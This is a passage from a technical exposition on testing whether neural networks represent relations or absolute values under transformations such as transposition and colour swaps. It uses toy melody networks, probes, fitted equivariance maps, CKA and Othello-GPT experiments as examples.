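The right-hand side contains only intervals, so every shift-invariant function is a function of the intervals. The melodies 60, 64, 67 and 62, 66, 69 both become 0, 4, 7. A real keyboard has ends, so there one would move the lowest note to zero instead. Santos-Escriche and colleagues cite the same construction for points in space, with one point as the landmark. They also cite a counterpart for rotations and reflections around a fixed centre, where invariant polynomials depend only on the dot products between points.

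A function that is invariant to renaming symbols can depend only on which positions hold equal symbols. For example, "la di la" and "ba tu ba" both become 1 2 1 when we number their symbols in order of first appearance. Some renaming turns either sequence into the other, so the function must give both the same value. If the task also uses fixed pairs, such as salt and pepper, the function can depend on those pairs as well.

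A perfect pass shows which function the model computes, but not how the model computes it. Even if the function can be written in terms of intervals, the network may never compute an interval. In practice, tests also cover only some of the inputs and transformations. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) declares a finite set of transformations for each test and treats the results as evidence about that set alone.

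### Three networks with the same answers

Suppose a network has to name three-note tunes in any key. Let the notes be the twelve note names on a circle, numbered from C as 0, so that transposing a tune never runs off the end of the keyboard. Then C, E, G is 0, 4, 7, and the same tune two semitones higher, D, F♯, A, is 2, 6, 9.

A *subtraction network* subtracts the first note from the other two. Both versions of the tune give 4 and 7, and the output layer has one entry for that pair.

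A *table network* has a separate hidden unit for every tune in every key, so it needs 240 units for 20 tunes. The notes C, E, G activate the unit for "this tune in C", and the notes D, F♯, A activate the unit for "this tune in D". The output layer adds up the activations of the twelve units for each tune. The network does this without ever comparing two notes.

An *averaging network* passes all twelve transpositions of the input through the same smaller network s and averages the results:

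F(x) = (1/12) Σ_c s(x + c)

F averages the output of s over the twelve transpositions of x. Transposing x only reorders the terms in this average, so F is invariant whatever s does. For example, suppose s outputs 1 for a particular tune when it starts on C, and 0 for every other input. Exactly one of the twelve transpositions of any melody starts on C, so F is 1/12 for that tune and 0 for other tunes, in every key. F therefore recognises the tune in any key even though s has a purely absolute code.

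These three networks give the same output for every input, so no output test can tell them apart, but damage or further training can. Deleting the entry for 4 and 7 from the subtraction network makes it fail on one tune in all keys. Deleting one unit of the table network makes it fail on one tune in one key, and deleting one of the twelve copies of s makes the averaging network fail on all the tunes in one key. After training on a new tune only in C, the subtraction and averaging networks could name it in all keys, while the table network would still need training on the other eleven versions.

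Trained networks can differ in this way too. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to turn a sequence of up to six digits into a single vector and then reproduce the digits from it. A network that read from left to right got 99.9 percent of the sequences right, and one that combined the digits along the branches of a tree got 98.9 percent. To find out how the vectors represented order, they built imitations of them by joining each digit to a vector for its role, such as "first" or "second from the end", and adding up the results. They then gave the imitations to the original output half of the network, without training it further.

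The tree network's output half worked well only with roles that gave a digit's place in the tree. For the left-to-right network, roles based on a digit's position from the beginning gave 87 percent accuracy, and roles based on its position from the end gave 11 percent. Roles that combined both positions gave more than 99 percent. The two networks did the task almost equally well, though they used different internal codes.

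### A relational code behind a wrong answer

A model can also fail an output test even though it has found the right relation. Suppose it has read "la di la, ba tu" and its hidden state contains the signal "same as the first item of this example". The correct next syllable is "ba". If "ba" did not appear in training, training has only ever lowered its score, so the output layer may give a familiar syllable a higher score.

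To check whether a model failed only because it couldn't output a fresh symbol, one can ask for an answer that doesn't require the symbol, such as the pattern label ABA or the number of the position that holds the answer. But these questions need their own training or examples, so a second failure might come from the new question format. Examining the hidden state directly avoids that problem and can also show whether the model had already failed to tell several fresh symbols apart.

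### Probes that must transfer

The simplest internal test is a probe, but training and testing it on the same keys reveals little. In the table network, a probe for one tune can be right every time by putting equal weight on the tune's twelve units, one for each key. If the probe is trained on only six keys, nothing in training puts weight on the units for the other six, so it fails in those keys. A probe trained on the subtraction network's hidden state in the same six keys works in all twelve. Li and Webb similarly trained probes on one rule and tested them on the other.

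A probe with several layers might learn to subtract pitches itself, in which case its success would be better evidence about the probe than about the model. A linear probe can't do this if the hidden state has a separate entry for each pitch, but it can if the hidden state contains the pitches as ordinary numbers, since x₂ − x₁ is a weighted sum. In that case, the probe would find the interval in every key even if no later layer used it.

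### Fitting a map between hidden states

Instead of looking for a particular relation, a tester can compare the whole hidden state before and after a transformation. Let h(x) be the hidden state for the melody x, and let T be a transposition. The test looks for a map M with

h(Tx) ≈ M h(x)

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) applied this test to image features in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They point out that the existence of some map M from h(x) to h(Tx) may mean very little. If no two inputs share a hidden state, one can always get from h(x) to h(Tx) by recovering x, transforming it and running the network again, however the network works. A useful M has to be simple, for example linear, and the same for every input.

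They first tried features that count the directions of edges in small patches of an image. They fitted M on 1,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly, since even a small grid of patches gave M about a million entries. A sparse method, which let each output depend on only five inputs, worked best. Turning an image by 180 degrees only rearranges these features, so a perfect M exists for that case. The sparse method found it, but least squares didn't, with or without the usual penalty on large weights. A bad fit can therefore result from the fitting method.

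For a convolutional network, they also measured whether the later layers could use the mapped features. They flipped an image, used M to undo the flip at some layer and let the rest of the network classify it. The network misclassified 43 percent of the original images. On vertically flipped images, the error was 75 percent without M, 43 percent with M at the first convolutional layer and 51 percent with M at the fifth. On mirror images, the error was only 44 percent without M, so the network was already nearly invariant to that change. Testers should always compare against using no map, because a map that fits well may be close to the identity.

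### Keeping the map from being trivial

The table network shows why the linear map M needs testing on held-out inputs. Transposing a tune by two semitones moves the activity from that tune's unit for C to its unit for D, so some linear map is exactly right for all 20 tunes. A map fitted on 19 of them will be right for those 19 but fail on the last, because the fit has no data on that tune's units. If the hidden state instead had one unit for each pitch at each position, all the tunes would share the same units, and a map fitted on some of them would work for the rest.

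Shuffled pairs provide a chance level here too. If M fits the real pairs hardly better than the shuffled ones, it has captured only what all melodies have in common.

Maps for different shifts should also be consistent with each other. In mathematics, a *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to every transformation so that composing two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices (*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, 2025). If M is the map for one semitone, then M² should predict the hidden state after two semitones and M⁵ the one after five. On the circle of twelve notes, M¹² should leave every hidden state unchanged. Suppose the penalty on large weights makes M shrink every vector by 5 percent. The error for one semitone is small, but after twelve applications each vector has only 54 percent of its original length. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*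 (2025) builds this consistency into the method by learning one matrix for each basic transformation and using its powers for the rest.

A tester who knows in advance how the hidden state should change doesn't need to fit M. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces* prescribes M, for example as a known reordering of tokens, so M can't adapt to whatever the network does. But if the prescribed M is wrong, an equivariant network will score badly, as with the image filter whose output changes sign.

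A poor linear fit can also mislead. Schlesinger and colleagues took an exactly equivariant representation and replaced part of it with squares of weighted sums. This lost no information, but squaring creates products of different entries, and no matrix can predict from the new values alone how those products change. The best fitted maps had errors near 0.7, where zero would be a perfect fit.

Their alternative, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), requires no map. It takes the dot product of the two hidden states for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average hidden state, and compares these numbers before and after the transformation. A rotation of the hidden space doesn't change any dot product, so it gives the maximum score of 1. The squared representation scored 0.74, and a filter without the symmetry scored 0.007. Schlesinger and colleagues prove that exact equivariance gives a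 score of 1 if the hidden states change by a rotation or reflection, but they stress that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee exact equivariance.

### Equivariant hidden states can be absolute

Even a perfect result on all these checks doesn't establish that a code is relational. The list of pitches 60, 64, 67 is an absolute code, but it would pass them all. Transposing by two semitones adds 2 to every entry, the same simple map works for all melodies, and the maps for successive shifts combine correctly. CKA also gives the list a score of 1, because subtracting the average removes the added constant. The circle of months is an absolute code too.

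A relational code should not change under an admissible transformation. Investigators should therefore look for a part of the hidden state that stays the same, then test whether the model uses it.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a transformer to classify shapes, using 16 rotated versions of each, and found that its attention weights stayed almost the same when they rotated new shapes. Ignoring the scaling, the attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀBxⱼ for a learned matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score depends only on the dot product of the two points, which rotation preserves. B doesn't have to meet this condition exactly for the weights to stay the same, since the softmax depends only on differences between the scores of one query.

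### Changing the hidden state

Investigators have to change a signal to find out whether a model uses it. Li and Webb do this with role swaps for patterns such as ABA. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) do it for counting in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks read 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then have to produce one response token for each demonstration token.

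Grant and colleagues suppose that some rotation Q of the hidden state h puts the count into a few entries of z = Qh. They copy those entries from a run on one sequence into a run on another, leave the other entries of z unchanged, and rotate back. If they insert the count from a sequence with seven demonstration tokens into a run on a sequence with three, the network should produce seven responses. They train Q on swaps of this kind, so the test favors the hypothesis. A failure may still mean only that a rotation can't isolate the count, and for such cases they also try more general linear maps.

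All the analysed networks had an accuracy above 99 percent. The recurrent ones kept a single count, which rose during the demonstration and fell during the response. Small transformers without position encoding kept no running count and recomputed the difference from all the earlier tokens at every step. Transformers with rotary encoding could partly rely on position, since the number of demonstration tokens also determines the trigger's position. They stopped doing so when the training data included filler tokens that broke this link. Accuracy on the original task would not have revealed these differences.

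### Mine and yours in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc turns over any opposing discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its input contains neither a picture of the board nor the colours of the discs, but the study's nonlinear probe could recover the state of each square from the model's activations.

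In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, so swapping all the colours, including that player's, doesn't change which moves are legal. A tester can't make this swap in the input, because a list of moves such as C4 or D3 doesn't mention colours. Only an internal test can therefore show whether the model has an absolute or a relational code for them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared the two in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The table shows how often different probes on a late layer gave the correct state of a square.

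| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |

Recognising the empty squares and guessing the colours would give about the same low score as the one for black and white. On average, 47 percent of the squares are empty over a whole game, so this strategy would be right about 73 percent of the time.

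The nonlinear probe's success doesn't mean that the model also represents discs as black or white, because the probe may be computing the colour itself. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then m · t is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. No weighted sum of m and t equals this product, but a nonlinear probe can learn it if the hidden state contains both m and t.

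Nanda and colleagues then changed an opponent's disc into one of the current player's in the model's hidden state by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step with a nonlinear probe, left 0.12. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even in a single-layer model.

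This is strong evidence for a relational code, but only for colour. The probe has separate directions for each of the 64 squares, so the code for location is absolute. Rotating the board by 180 degrees is also admissible, because the starting position looks the same afterwards. A tester could replace every move in the input with its rotated counterpart and measure whether the predictions rotate in the same way.

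The board code doesn't explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board code in that phase still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the code alongside whatever else it has learned.

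### Two vocabularies for the same game

Othello-GPT's input tokens name squares but don't indicate colour. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on both classic Othello and a version they call Iago, which has the same rules but assigns the tokens to different squares. A token that means C4 in a classic game might mean G7 in an Iago game. After training on 20 million games of each kind, the model predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both.

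Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe on each version, which gave them 192 directions per layer, one for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty") of each of the 64 squares. They compared the directions for the same square and state across versions. The average cosine similarity was 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After a Procrustes alignment, it was 0.98.

The second figure needs a baseline because the alignment is scored on the same directions it was fitted to. In the 512-dimensional hidden space, a rotation could map any 192 perpendicular directions exactly onto any other 192. Aligning random directions with a similar distribution gave a similarity of 0.68, so only the excess over 0.68 is evidence that the two sets have the same shape.

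A further experiment avoids this problem by using held-out games. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation Ω on pairs of activations from corresponding classic and Iago games, pooling all layers and positions. They then gave the model new classic games, applied Ω at one layer and scored its predictions as Iago moves. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for a uniform guess over all moves, and negative for anything worse. It was −2.9 without the rotation, because the model confidently predicted classic moves, and rose to nearly 1 when they applied Ω at any of the first seven layers.

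That one rotation works at seven different layers also says something about the layers themselves. Rotating before a layer or after it leads to nearly the same predictions, so the layer L must approximately satisfy

L(Ωh) = ΩL(h)

at least for the parts of h that affect the output. This is the equation for equivariance, applied to a component of the model.

At the eighth and last layer, the rotation worked for the earliest predictions but got worse as the games went on. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the rotation coming too late to redirect a computation the model has already done with classic tokens. But if the final states of corresponding games differed only by Ω, the output layer would still give the right Iago moves. The rotation evidently fits the last layer less well, a possibility they also mention. Fitting a separate rotation to that layer would show whether a different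 one works there.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. The similarity of 0.03 before alignment supports a narrower conclusion, that the model has two copies of the same geometry, which point in unrelated directions, and that its layers process both copies alike. If the hidden state were invariant to renaming, "C4 is mine" would have the same direction in both versions. Having separate copies makes the model more like the table network than the subtraction network, with two vocabularies in place of twelve keys. The experiment doesn't test a third vocabulary, and each model was trained only once. Two models trained separately, one on each version, might also match after a rotation, and comparing them would show how much of the correspondence comes from learning both versions together.

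Chawla and colleagues also paired classic Othello with games that have different rules but the same tokens, and here the model did share directions between games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost of the enclosed discs. The probe for this variant had a similarity of about 0.95 to the classic probe in most layers, without any rotation. A small circuit in the middle layers tracks which game is in progress. When the researchers disabled it, the model's probability for legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but its probability for moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115, a fault that would barely show in an average over ordinary positions.

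### Combining the two kinds of test

The table below lists the conclusions that different combinations of results support. A "stable, used signal" is a part of the hidden state that stays the same under the transformation and that alters the answer in the expected way when investigators change it. A "regular map" means that the hidden state changes by one simple map, which also works on held-out inputs, but investigators have found no stable, used signal.

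| Output test | Internal test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Stable, used signal | The model has a relational code and uses it, at least for the inputs and transformations tested. |
| Pass | Regular map | The hidden state is an absolute code with a regular geometry. A later layer may compute the relation or remove the difference. |
| Pass | Neither | The model may have stored separate solutions, or its code may be too nonlinear for the test. Held-out combinations can help decide. |
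| Fail | Stable, used signal | The model has a relational code, and the error probably arises elsewhere, for example in naming a fresh symbol. |
| Fail | Regular map | The hidden state contains what the model would need to compute the relation, but the model doesn't use it reliably. |
| Fail | Neither | There is no evidence of a relational code, provided that the transformation was admissible and the inputs were not unusual in some other way. |
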